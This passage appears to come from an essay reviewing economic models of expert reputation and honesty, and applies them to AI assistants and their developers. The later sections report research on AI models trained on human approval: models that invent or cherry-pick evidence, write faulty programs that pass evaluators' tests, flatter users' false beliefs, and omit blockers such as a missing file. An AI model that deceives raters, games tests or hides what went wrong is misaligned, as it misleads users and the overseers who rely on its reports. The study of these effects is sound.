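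| What the expert does, and how the client takes it | Competent expert's payoff | Incompetent expert's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer, which leaves her belief unchanged | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bare answer, which she takes as a sign of incompetence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional advice, which leaves her belief unchanged until the outcome | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Conditional advice, which she takes as proof of competence | 1.7 | 1.5 |

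A bare answer is right half the time, so it is worth 0.5 on average, and keeping the job is worth another 1. A competent expert who states the condition is right 70% of the time. If the client's belief hasn't changed beforehand, he keeps his job only when he is right, so he gets 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The incompetent expert gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

Suppose competent and incompetent experts both give bare answers, and stating a condition wouldn't change the client's belief about an expert's competence before she saw the outcome. Each expert gets 1.5. Stating a condition would reduce this to 1.4 for the competent expert and 1.0 for the incompetent one, so neither does it. Now suppose both state their conditions, and the client would take a bare answer as a sign of incompetence. The competent expert gets 1.4 and the incompetent one gets 1.0, and either would get only 0.5 by leaving the condition out.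 Both arrangements are therefore stable.

Under the usual method, Davies's limit of 0.67 can still be read as the wage above which a competent expert is content to give bare answers, provided everyone else does and an unexpected condition would leave the client's belief unchanged. But a higher wage doesn't rule out conditional advice, because it also increases what an expert loses by giving an unexpected bare answer. When the client treats silence as a sign of incompetence, competent and incompetent experts both state their conditions at any wage. Davies's conclusion that only experts with little to lose will state their conditions therefore doesn't apply to experts who know their own competence.

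Silence may not be stable. Suppose competent and incompetent experts both give bare answers, and one expert unexpectedly states a condition. The client could ask who stood to gain by it. An incompetent expert could get at most 1.5, which he had already, while a competent one could get as much as 1.7. If she concludes that the expert must be competent, competent experts will start to state their conditions and the silence will end. Game theorists sometimes reject equilibria on these grounds. But this is a lot to expect of the client, who has to work out the motives behind behaviour she has never seen before.

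### What counts as normal

Whether clients think less of an expert who answers without giving reasons depends on what they are used to. If doctors rarely explain themselves, a patient has no cause to think less of one who doesn't, but if most doctors do, the one who doesn't stands out. A doctor may therefore explain himself in one hospital and not in another, even if his knowledge and wage are the same in both.

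Experts and clients would choose different norms. In the example, both kinds of expert earn more when nobody states a condition. If half of experts are competent, the client is right 60% of the time when everyone states a condition and 50% of the time when nobody does. Stated conditions also give her a chance to learn which experts are competent. Experts who set their own norms therefore have a reason to settle on silence, even if each would go along with a norm of explaining.

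Silence can also be good news when the norm is to disclose bad news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a firm that can pay to announce good news and may face an expensive lawsuit if it hides bad news that later comes out. The paper cites the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. In the model, silence lowers the share price when investors expect firms to announce good news, but raises it when they expect firms to announce bad news. In the second case, firms with good news can save the cost of announcing it. Similarly, a patient whose doctor always warns of dangerous side effects can take some comfort from hearing no warning.

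Silence can't fully reassure investors, because a firm in trouble can also stay silent. If investors took silence as proof that all was well, troubled firms would have a strong reason to say nothing. In the equilibrium that Marinovic and Varas describe, these firms reveal bad news only some of the time.

Like a norm, a company's default for whether its AI assistant shows reasoning affects what users can infer when they see none. Users can't infer anything about a particular answer from missing reasoning if the assistant never shows any, but they may wonder about the answer if it usually does. The default therefore affects the incentive to explain, because it helps determine the consequences of leaving out an explanation.

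### Do people notice what is missing?

A norm that experts explain their advice discourages silence only if clients think worse of experts who stay silent. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this kind of inference in a laboratory game where one player could disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately, and how much they withheld was closely related to their predictions.

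In the example of the audited doctors, suppose half of patients follow the full argument and the other half assume that a silent doctor is average. By staying silent, the 50% doctor earns $50 from each patient in the first group and $70 from each in the second, or $60 on average. The better doctors still show their records, so the second group doesn't prevent most disclosure. But each patient in that group overpays the worst doctor by $20, which gives him a good reason to stay silent.

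People may be even less sceptical outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues' receivers knew they were playing a game about disclosure, while a patient who gets a bare answer may not know that there was a condition the doctor could have mentioned. Feedback would help her, but she seldom finds out afterwards what the doctor could have told her. She may do better when she can see that she is getting only part of the evidence. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which senders chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions, though some receivers may not have fully allowed for the selection.

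Silence can be safer for an expert when clients have other favourable information about him. *When Public Signals Backfire* (2026) studies partly naive receivers who also see a public signal related to what the sender knows. In its laboratory experiment, senders disclosed less when the signal was more favourable, and receivers' guesses about silent senders moved towards the signal. The signal could leave receivers knowing less than they would have without it, and this loss was greatest when the signal was moderately informative. A hospital's good reputation might have this effect if patients assume its doctors are competent and the doctors therefore feel less need to show their records.

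Davies's model can be used to roughly estimate how many clients must be sceptical to sustain a norm of explaining. Suppose again that σ is 0.1, w is 1 and both kinds of expert state their conditions, but that only a share s of clients would take a bare answer as a sign of incompetence, while the rest would leave their belief unchanged. An expert who gives a bare answer then gets 1.5 − s on average. The incompetent expert gets 1.0 by stating a condition, and so will continue to do so only if s is at least 0.5. The competent expert gets 1.4, and so will continue if s is at least 0.1.

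## Does checking an expert's reasons make the advice more honest?

Expecting experts to explain their advice can make them say more, but they may not say what they believe. A doctor who has to give a reason can give the one his patient expects, or claim to know something he doesn't. Whether he does depends partly on what the patient can check. She may be able to find out whether his prediction came true, which treatment he chose, whether her question had an answer at all, or whether his reasons are consistent with each other. Economists have modelled each of these checks, and some of the checks can make experts less honest.

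### Checking whether the expert was right

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert who privately observes a signal about the world, reports it to an evaluator, and wants only to seem well informed. "Cheap talk" is the economists' term for claims that take no money or effort to make. The evaluator later compares the report with what happened, whereas in Davies's model the client judges whether acting on the advice worked. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that their expert typically doesn't want to report his signal truthfully.

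Suppose a patient thinks a drug has an 80% chance of helping her. Her doctor runs a private test, which is right 90% of the time if he is competent and 50% of the time if he isn't. He is equally likely to be either, and he doesn't know which. The test indicates that the drug will harm her. Since such tests are right 70% of the time on average, the chance that the drug will help falls only to 63%.

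If the patient assumes that he reports his test results truthfully, a correct report raises her estimate of his competence from 0.5 to 0.64, and an incorrect one lowers it to 0.17. If he says "harm", he has a 37% chance of being right and an expected reputation of 0.34. If he says "help", he has a 63% chance of being right and an expected reputation of 0.47, so he says "help", which she already believes.

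Competent doctors get a "harm" result for 26% of patients like her, and incompetent doctors for 50%, so reporting his surprising result truthfully would give her a reason to doubt his competence even before the outcome is known. In this example, the doctor will report truthfully only if the patient's initial belief is between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, a patient who understands his incentives learns nothing from his report.

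Davies's expert withholds a condition only if his reputation payoff is concave, but this doctor would misreport even if his income rose in proportion to his reputation. He has seen a test result that the patient hasn't, so he can raise his reputation on average by misreporting.

The misreport may not change her decision, since the drug is the better bet at both 63% and the 90% that a "help" result would imply. But she would want to know which figure applied if the drug were expensive or if she could wait for another one. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) find a similar loss when signals vary continuously in strength. However many messages the expert can choose from, he can credibly send at most two, which convey the direction of his information but not its strength. Evaluators also learn about his ability slowly.

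Consulting a second expert may make advice more honest. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a receiver consults two experts and chooses between them. Their rewards depend on her choice, not directly on her opinion of their ability, which can remove their incentive to lean towards what she already believes.

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested the basic theory in a laboratory. One participant received private information about an outcome and sent a message to another, who used the message and the outcome to judge how well informed the sender was. The experimenters varied how uncertain the outcome was. Senders often misreported, even where truthful reporting was consistent with the theory, but they were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts.

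Evaluators had trouble learning how senders behaved. A correct report is weak evidence of ability when everybody gives the safe answer, so evaluators should give accuracy less weight when misreporting is likely. The journal version, *Looking into crystal balls* (2023), reports that they gave it more weight in those cases. When computers played the evaluators, senders learned to respond well to them, and told the truth when the outcome was very uncertain and the computers treated messages as truthful. Some of the dishonesty in the main experiment may therefore have occurred because human evaluators were hard to predict.

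In Bocconi University's *why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari recommends judging experts by their accuracy after the event, not by the advice itself. That would not make the doctor in the example truthful, because "help" is still the answer more likely to prove right. Rewarding accuracy would get the doctor to give his best guess, which already takes into account what the patient believed, rather than his test result.

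### Checking what the expert did

An expert may also make the decision himself, as a surgeon or fund manager does, and the client may see both the decision and its result. Prat's 2005 paper *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* shows that seeing the decision can hurt the client. Backus and Little's *I Don't Know* (2018) cites it among work in which transparency worsens outcomes by distorting reputational incentives.

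Suppose a hospital doctor decides which patients receive a drug that would help half of them and harm the other half. Incompetent doctors see danger signs in 70% of patients, whether or not the drug would harm them. Competent doctors see danger signs in 70% of the patients it would harm but in only 10% of those it would help. Half of doctors are competent, and none knows whether he is. A doctor who withholds the drug when he sees danger signs and gives it otherwise will be right 80% of the time if he is competent and 50% if he isn't, or 65% on average.

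If the hospital manager learns only whether each decision was right, a right decision raises her estimate of the doctor's competence to 0.62 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.29. The doctor therefore wants to be right as often as possible, so he pays attention to the danger signs.

Now suppose she also sees whether he gave the drug. If it turns out that the drug would help the patient, her estimate rises to 0.75 if he gave it and falls to 0.13 if he withheld it. If it turns out that the drug would harm the patient, her estimate stays at 0.5 either way, because competent and incompetent doctors see danger signs in such patients equally often. Giving the drug can only improve his reputation and withholding it can only damage it, so he gives it to everyone and is right half the time. Every doctor does the same, so the manager also learns nothing about who is competent.

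Prat explains this conformity as the expert acting the way people expect an able expert to act. Competent doctors who followed their own judgement would give the drug to 60% of patients, and incompetent ones to 30%, so giving it looks competent. Under some conditions, which Prat derives, the client would do better to commit to not seeing the action. In this example, seeing the decision would do no harm if competent and incompetent doctors differed only in how often they were right, and not in which way they tended to err. An expert who has to show his working could also be tempted to look competent. A doctor who must list the tests he ordered, for example, may order the ones that good doctors are known for ordering.

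### Checking whether the question had an answer

The experts described so far always have some information, but real experts often have none and may not want to say so. In the journal version of *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2020) model an expert who is asked a question that may be unanswerable. A competent expert learns the answer if there is one, and otherwise learns that there isn't. An incompetent expert learns neither the answer nor whether there is one. Both types know whether they are competent and care mainly about their reputation.

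In their running example, a regulator asks a scientist whether a chemical is harmful. Half of scientists are competent, the research literature answers 30% of such questions, and the regulator starts out 60% sure that the chemical is harmful. If scientists are honest, a scientist who reports an answer must be competent. One who says "I don't know" may be a competent scientist whose question the literature doesn't answer (35% of all cases) or an incompetent scientist (50%). After hearing "I don't know", the regulator therefore lowers the probability that the scientist is competent from 50% to 41%.

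The table shows the reputation that a scientist who doesn't know whether the chemical is harmful can expect if he admits it, and the reputation he can expect if he claims to know that it is harmful and the regulator assumes that scientists are honest.

| What the regulator later checks | Competent scientist: admits / claims to know | Incompetent scientist: admits / claims to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 / 1 | 0.41 / 1 |
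| Whether the answer was right | 0.41 / at least 0.76 | 0.41 / at least 0.76 |
| Whether the question had an answer | 0.50 / 0 | 0.35 / 0.30 |

If the regulator checks nothing, a scientist who claims to know the answer always looks competent. If she checks his answer, a scientist who guesses still has a 60% chance of being right and looking competent. When he guesses wrong, she knows that he had no answer, but competent scientists sometimes have none either, so her estimate of the probability that he is competent falls to no less than 0.41. If he guesses, her estimate therefore averages at least 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.41, or 0.76, compared with 0.41 if he admits he doesn't know. So both competent and incompetent scientists guess when they have no answer.

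This argument assumes that the regulator can't infer incompetence from a guess that competent and incompetent scientists have the same reason to make. The example doesn't need that assumption, because even if a wrong guess completely ruined a scientist's reputation, guessing would be worth 0.60 and admitting ignorance only 0.41. But if 90% of scientists were competent, admitting ignorance would be worth 0.86, and a harsh enough regulator could get honest answers by checking them for accuracy. Backus and Little acknowledge that their comparisons are less clear-cut without the assumption.

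Checking whether the question had an answer affects the two kinds of scientist differently. A competent one who finds no answer knows the check will show he was right if he says so and wrong if he bluffs. An incompetent one doesn't know what the check will show. If he admits ignorance, he keeps a reputation of 0.5 in the 70% of cases where there was no answer and looks incompetent in the rest, for an expected reputation of 0.35. If he bluffs, he looks competent in the 30% of cases where there was an answer and incompetent in the rest, for an expected reputation of 0.30. He therefore does slightly better to admit ignorance.

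In general, if pg is the share of experts who are competent and pe is the share of questions that have answers, full honesty requires pe to be no more than pg / (1 + pg), which is one third in the example. Experts must also care at least a little about the decision, or those who know the answer have no reason to report it correctly.

When more questions have answers, incompetent scientists start to bluff. If 40% of questions have answers, they bluff a fifth of the time. If two thirds or more do, they always bluff, so only competent scientists say "I don't know". Bluffing can make decisions worse even as more questions become answerable. Backus and Little score the regulation from 0 (completely wrong) to 1 (exactly right). In the example, its average score falls from 0.800 to 0.792 as the share of answerable questions rises from a third to 40%, because the regulator trusts every confident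 answer less.

A scientist who cares enough about good regulation will admit ignorance whatever the regulator checks. If she checks only the answer, he must give good regulation about 2.2 times as much weight as his reputation before he will admit it. If she checks whether the question had an answer, almost any weight on good regulation is enough.

Checking whether a question could be answered takes some expertise. Backus and Little suggest peer review, or asking other experts how good the available evidence is. Events can also settle it, as when an election is so close that nobody could have predicted the winner. In their 2018 version, they suggest having experts manage other experts, particularly in fields with many difficult questions. If a justification showed where the expert looked for an answer and what he found, it could help a knowledgeable reader judge whether there was one.

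### Checking whether the reasons fit together

An expert may also mislead out of self-interest, rather than to seem competent. For example, a surgeon who earns money from operations may perform too many, even if nobody doubts his skill. In *Strategic Justifications*, Patil (2024) asks whether having to justify decisions restrains such an expert.

The surgeon decides for many patients. An auditor then sees every decision and all the medical evidence, but has to learn from the surgeon how strong each kind of evidence is. If no consistent account of those strengths makes every decision look best for the patient, the surgeon faces a penalty, such as losing his licence, severe enough that he will always avoid it.

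The strength of a test result is how many times more common it is among patients who need the operation than among those who don't. Suppose that half of patients need it, and that results are weak, medium or strong, with true strengths of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0. Each result is equally common among patients who don't need the operation. The auditor doesn't know the three strengths, but he knows that they rise from weak to strong. He also knows that they average 1, because the shares of patients with each result add up to 100%.

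Each patient has a figure for the harm an unnecessary operation would do her, relative to the harm of missing a necessary one. She should have the operation if her figure is no higher than the strength of her result. The surgeon values an unnecessary operation 0.6 more than the patient does, so he wants to operate whenever her figure is up to 0.6 above that strength. To justify these extra operations, he would have to claim strengths of 0.8, 1.4 and 2.6. The auditor would reject these claims because they average 1.6.

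Whether the surgeon can get away with a smaller exaggeration depends on his patients. Suppose first that their figures range from 0 to 2.5. If he overstates weak evidence, he must understate other evidence to keep the average at 1, and then refuse operations that his account no longer supports. The operations he gives up would have benefited both him and the patients, while the ones he gains would benefit only him. Because he also cares about his patients, he prefers to report the true strengths and make the decisions that are best for them, even though the auditor can't verify any of the numbers.

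Now suppose the figures range only from 0 to 1.5. Every patient with strong evidence should have the operation, and would still need it if the evidence had a strength of 1.5 instead of 2.0. The surgeon can therefore understate strong evidence by 0.5 without giving up any operations. He uses the 0.5 to exaggerate the other evidence.

| Test result | True strength | Surgeon's claim | Surgeon's claim if the auditor knows the strength of weak evidence |
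|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| Strong | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three sets of numbers rise from weak to strong and average 1, so the auditor can't fault any of them. The last column shows how a better-informed auditor can leave patients worse off. Because the surgeon can no longer exaggerate weak evidence, he exaggerates medium evidence twice as much. The harm at each level grows with the square of the exaggeration, since larger exaggerations persuade patients who have more to lose. One exaggeration of 0.5 therefore does twice as much harm as two of 0.25 combined.

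The auditor's extra knowledge can also help. If the surgeon valued unnecessary operations only 0.3 more than his patients did, he would want to exaggerate medium evidence by at most 0.3, and the same knowledge would reduce the total harm by more than a quarter. It would be even better for the auditor to know the strength of strong evidence, because the surgeon could then no longer understate it and would have no way to offset exaggerations elsewhere.

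Patil finds that, under some additional assumptions, similar distortions remain when the auditor understands the surgeon's incentives and rejects accounts that a dishonest surgeon would give. The working paper is marked preliminary, and its positive result depends on the auditor seeing many decisions at once. A patient who hears one explanation for one operation has nothing to compare it with, so the surgeon could overstate the evidence for that operation without having to understate the evidence for any other.

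### Avoiding the check

Checking an expert's advice against outcomes works only if the advice produces one. Lukyanov and several co-authors have studied experts who prefer to avoid giving such advice. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, only risky advice reveals anything about an expert's ability, and well-regarded experts can be more cautious about giving it. Because those experts wait for stronger evidence, their risky recommendations should be rarer but succeed more often.

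In the 2025 version of their model, Lukyanov and Vlasova found that stricter approval of risky recommendations meant fewer went ahead but didn't change how much evidence experts needed before making one. In the February 2026 version, stricter approval also makes experts more cautious. The difference seems to come from how the model treats vetoes. In the earlier version, a veto left the expert's reputation intact, while in the later version's payoff formula, he gets no reputation payoff after one. The earlier assumption seems more realistic when the expert isn't to blame for the veto.

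An expert may also withhold advice because, if the client works hard to follow it and the project still fails, the expert is more likely to be blamed. In the October 2026 version of *Endogenous Vindication*, a project's success depends on the expert's ability and the client's effort. Suppose that, with full effort, a project succeeds 90% of the time if the expert is competent and 50% if he isn't, and that half effort halves both rates. Success then raises the expert's reputation, measured as the probability that he is competent, from 0.5 to 0.64 at either level of effort. Failure lowers it to 0.42 after half effort and to 0.17 after full effort.

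Making effort easier for the client can prevent projects because it leads her to work harder. If the expert's reputation payoff is concave enough, he stops advising permanently, and the client loses more than she gained from the easier effort. Reducing the fixed cost of starting a project doesn't have this effect because it leaves her effort unchanged. The paper proves only that easier effort can prevent projects, not that it commonly does. It also finds that occasional outside reports on the expert's ordinary work eventually reveal his ability, but clients may wait a long time for advice.

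*Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) describes a less direct way to avoid a test. A technical adviser warns a project team that the standard method may fail. If the team uses that method anyway, everyone finds out whether the warning was right. But if it uses a more intensive method that always works, the project's success doesn't show whether the extra expense was necessary.

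Suppose a completed project is worth 1 and the team thinks the warning has a 60% chance of being right. The standard method then works 40% of the time. If it costs 0.1, it is worth 0.3 on average to a team that learned it by watching the previous team. Working it out independently costs another 0.15, which leaves 0.15. The intensive method costs 0.8 and is worth 0.2, so only a team with practical experience tests the warning.

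In the equilibrium that Lashkery and Lukyanov construct, the adviser lets one team test a warning. If the result improves his reputation, he withholds the next project. Nobody uses the standard method while the following team is watching, so that team doesn't learn it. When the adviser resumes, the team chooses the intensive method and the warning goes largely untested. Earlier results stay public, but new ones become harder to produce. Occasional reviews of warnings continue and eventually expose an adviser of low ability, but this can take a long time.

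### Why the models disagree

The models differ in what they mean by competence and in what they let the client check.

| Model | What a competent expert has | What the client or auditor checks | How the expert may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies | A condition that predicts when to act | Whether acting on the advice worked | Leaves out the condition |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen | A more accurate signal | Whether the report was right | Says what the client already believes |
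| Prat | A more accurate signal | What the expert did and how it turned out | Does what able experts usually do |
| Backus and Little | The answer, or the knowledge that there isn't one | The answer, or whether there was one | Claims to know |
| Patil | Not in question | Whether the reasons and decisions are consistent | Overstates weak evidence and understates strong evidence |
| Lashkery and Lukyanov | More accurate warnings | Whether the warning was right, if the team tests it | Withholds projects to discourage tests |

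In all of them, the expert anticipates the check and adjusts his behaviour to it. A check therefore makes him honest only if honesty serves him better than the alternatives, so more information doesn't always help the client. Even Patil's surgeon, who has no reputation for ability to protect, is honest only when a consistent lie would mean giving up operations he wants to perform.

The models differ on whether concern for reputation makes experts say too much or too little. Backus and Little's experts pretend to know things they don't, while Davies describes competent experts who "pretend to be ignorant" by leaving out the condition. The difference comes from how the client treats an expert who offers nothing specific. Backus and Little's regulator thinks less of a scientist who says "I don't know", which tempts the scientist to bluff. In Davies's main model, an answer without the condition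 doesn't change the client's opinion of the expert, so the expert has no need to bluff.

The papers also differ on whether clients benefit from knowing more. Backus and Little's regulator gets more honest answers if she can tell which questions have answers, because incompetent scientists are unable to judge this. Patil's auditor may learn only about the evidence that the surgeon can most easily stop exaggerating, in which case the surgeon exaggerates something else. The value of a client's expertise therefore depends on whether it covers what the expert would otherwise misrepresent.

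None of these models has a client who can find the mistake in an argument. Patil's auditor comes closest, but he can detect only inconsistency, so he would accept a false but consistent account, such as the surgeon's claims in the table.

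## Who has a reputation to protect when the adviser is an AI?

The experts in these models lose income or standing when clients doubt them. An AI assistant earns no wage, so ψ may have to represent someone else's payoff. Davies allows for this. A health official, for example, may care about public trust in his agency as well as in himself. An assistant's answers can likewise affect trust in the company that developed it and in the business that offers it to customers. Training can also make a model behave as if it had a reputation of its own.

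### Companies with something to lose

The developer's income depends on users' trust, but the effect of trust varies with how they pay. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether she thinks the assistant is right 85% or 95% of the time, so the developer earns nothing extra from her added trust, but it loses the whole fee if she loses enough trust to cancel. A customer who pays per question may ask more as her trust grows, so the developer has more to gain by proving its competence to her. A year-long business contract delays any loss until renewal, a little like a temporary guarantee of re-hiring.

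Developers want to look competent. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported the highest score the model had reached at any effort setting, according to Fortune (2026). Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told the magazine that rerunning tests under different conditions to maximise scores is quick and "better for their marketing". But OpenAI explained in a disclaimer how it had chosen the scores, so careful readers could take that into account.

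A business that deploys a model, such as a bank that uses one in its chatbot, is both a client of the developer and an adviser to its own customers. As a client, the bank wants to see the model's reasoning to judge whether to keep paying for the model. As an adviser, it may not want its customers to see that reasoning, because they will blame the bank for mistakes, and many won't know whose model it uses. Unlike a doctor, who can't replace his own judgement, the bank can also replace a model that embarrasses it. The manager who chose the model has a career to protect too. Like the herding managers, she may prefer the model everyone else uses, because she will then share the blame if it fails.

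### Training a model to look right

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This rewards accuracy when people can tell which answers are right, but otherwise it rewards answers that look right. In that case, the reward plays the role of ψ, whether or not the assistant wants anything.

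But this reward doesn't encourage silence the way Davies's ψ does. Davies's client judges the expert by the outcome, so the expert is safest saying little. A rater usually judges an answer on reading it, before the outcome is known, and may prefer a persuasive justification to none. Training on approval should therefore lead an AI to give convincing reasons more often than to withhold its reasons.

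Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported such an effect. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge the output within three or ten minutes. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output after the models were trained, although hardly any more of it was correct. In one version of the story task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

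The experiment had serious faults, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model wasn't given the story. The assistant could therefore learn to be persuasive but had little chance to learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the story task with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer traded accuracy for reward. When they gave the newer model shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but the trade-off didn't return. They had too little computing power to investigate why, and they didn't repeat the tests on people. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does.

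Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and say this has happened in real products through feedback from users rather than paid annotators. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user told the model that they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

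Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a bias in ratings makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

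Suppose an assistant agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction, and β is 1. Training multiplies the weight on agreement by 2.72, so the assistant then agrees 40% of the time (0.544 / 1.344). If it had agreed only 1% of the time before training, it would agree 2.7% of the time afterward. The same bias therefore does less damage when the model rarely agreed with the false belief before training.

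Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without training the reward model to favour it. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time over each of nine ordinary corrections, but only 1% of the time over a tenth, outstanding one. The result depends on the average of the log odds, the logarithm of the chance that raters choose agreement divided by the chance that they don't. Here the average is about −0.09, because the raters' strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs their mild preference for agreement in the other nine comparisons. The reward model therefore scores corrections higher on average.

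Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a mistaken belief. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so optimising for approval can also improve honesty.

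These models have learned to tell people what they already believe, much as Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert does with a client. The cause may differ, since a rater may like agreement because it feels supportive and not because it seems expert. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because raters then reward their own misconceptions. Products that learn from their users' ratings have the same person do both, but the conjecture still needs testing.

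A model can also look competent by leaving out what went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Suppose a missing file stops a model from finishing part of a task, and its answer doesn't mention the file. A rater who doesn't know the file was missing has no reason to mark the answer down, so training on approval would do little to discourage the omission.

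### The leader and the challenger

How much a developer can lose by exposing its model's competence depends on its rivals. If users choose whichever assistant they think is most likely to be competent, the best rival's reputation acts as Davies's threshold for keeping the job. A developer just ahead of its rivals should then have the most to lose from showing reasoning that lets users judge its model. One just behind should have reason to take the risk, because it will win no users unless their opinion of its model changes.

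Real users switch at different points, because some are loyal and some would have to move years of work to another service. The payoff therefore depends on the share of users whose threshold the developer still exceeds. If most thresholds are close together, the payoff is convex below them and concave above them. The prediction is similar, except that the leader would lose its users gradually.

The challenger can also change the threshold by showing its own reasoning, which is a bigger complication. Suppose users think the leader has a 0.55 chance of being competent and the challenger a 0.5 chance. As with the doctor's blood test, a competent developer's reasoning leads to the right decision 90% of the time and an incompetent one's 50%. Each developer that shows its reasoning is tested this way once, and users then choose the developer they think is more likely to be competent. The table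 gives the leader's chance of staying ahead. This calculation extends Davies's model and is not in the paper.

| | Challenger gives bare answers | Challenger shows reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Leader gives bare answers | 100% | 30% |
| Leader shows reasoning | 72% | 80% |

If the challenger gives answers without reasoning, the leader should too. But if the challenger shows its reasoning, it has a 70% chance of overtaking a leader that doesn't, and the leader does much better by showing its own. When each developer can see and respond to the other's choice, the leader ends up showing its reasoning, whichever decides first.

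A leader can hide its reasoning more safely when its lead is larger. If users put its chance of being competent at 0.7, one success raises the challenger only to 0.64, which isn't enough to overtake it. One failure would drop the leader to 0.32. So the developer with the most reason to hide its reasoning may be one far enough ahead to keep its lead after a challenger's success, but not after its own visible failure. This is a prediction, which researchers could test by comparing how much reasoning a developer displays before and after a rival overtakes it.

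### How an AI differs from a single expert

A doctor may not know how good he is, but an AI developer can measure how good its model is. If it grades 10,000 of the model's answers to one kind of question, it will know the model's accuracy on those questions to within about a percentage point. A single user knows far less. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, about one user in five will see it get at least 18 of their first 20 questions right, and 18 is the average score for an assistant that is right 90% of the time.

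This weakens the argument from concave payoffs, which applies to an adviser who doesn't know how a test of his competence will turn out. A developer that already knows its model's accuracy gains by revealing it if users expect less, and loses if they expect more. Such a developer is more like the doctors with audited records, who ended up disclosing them when patients were sceptical.

Mistakes are also more informative when one model serves millions of people. A screenshot of an assistant's error is evidence to everyone who uses that assistant, whereas a patient learns little about her own doctor from another doctor's error.

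Public tests already reveal much of a model's competence, so hiding its reasoning conceals less than a doctor's silence would. But a good overall score may be a poor guide to performance on a particular task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied greatly even between prediction tasks based on the same dataset. It also found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were comparatively unreliable predictors of how well they would do. A user with an unusual task may therefore need to see the reasoning even when the model does well on public tests.

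*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave when they can't tell good AI systems from bad ones. In economics, a "lemon" is a low-quality product that buyers can't distinguish from a good one. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin-cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, depending on the condition.

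Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw accuracy ratings, but a third of the lemons had high ratings. A final group of 30 faced nine lemons but also saw ratings of data quality, which let them identify the one good system with certainty. The researchers replaced the systems after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

The first two results columns show how accurate the AI would be if participants chose a system at random or only from the highly rated ones. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

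| Lemons among the ten systems | AI accuracy, random choice | AI accuracy, highly rated systems only | Decisions delegated, with or without accuracy ratings | Extra right decisions in ten from seeing accuracy ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

Participants delegated too little to the AI systems when most were good and too much when most were bad, and they learned little over the 30 decisions. Accuracy ratings helped them avoid bad systems but didn't significantly change how often they delegated. The group with full information got about three more decisions in ten right than people who faced nine bad systems with no information. But the full-information group still delegated only 58% of decisions, even though they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time.

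Without ratings, participants chose lemons (poor systems) about as often as they would have by chance. A lemon therefore attracted about as many users as a good system, and would have lost some of them if its quality had been visible. This supports the idea that developers of poor systems benefit from secrecy. But it doesn't show how developers behave, because the simulated systems couldn't control what participants saw or build a reputation.

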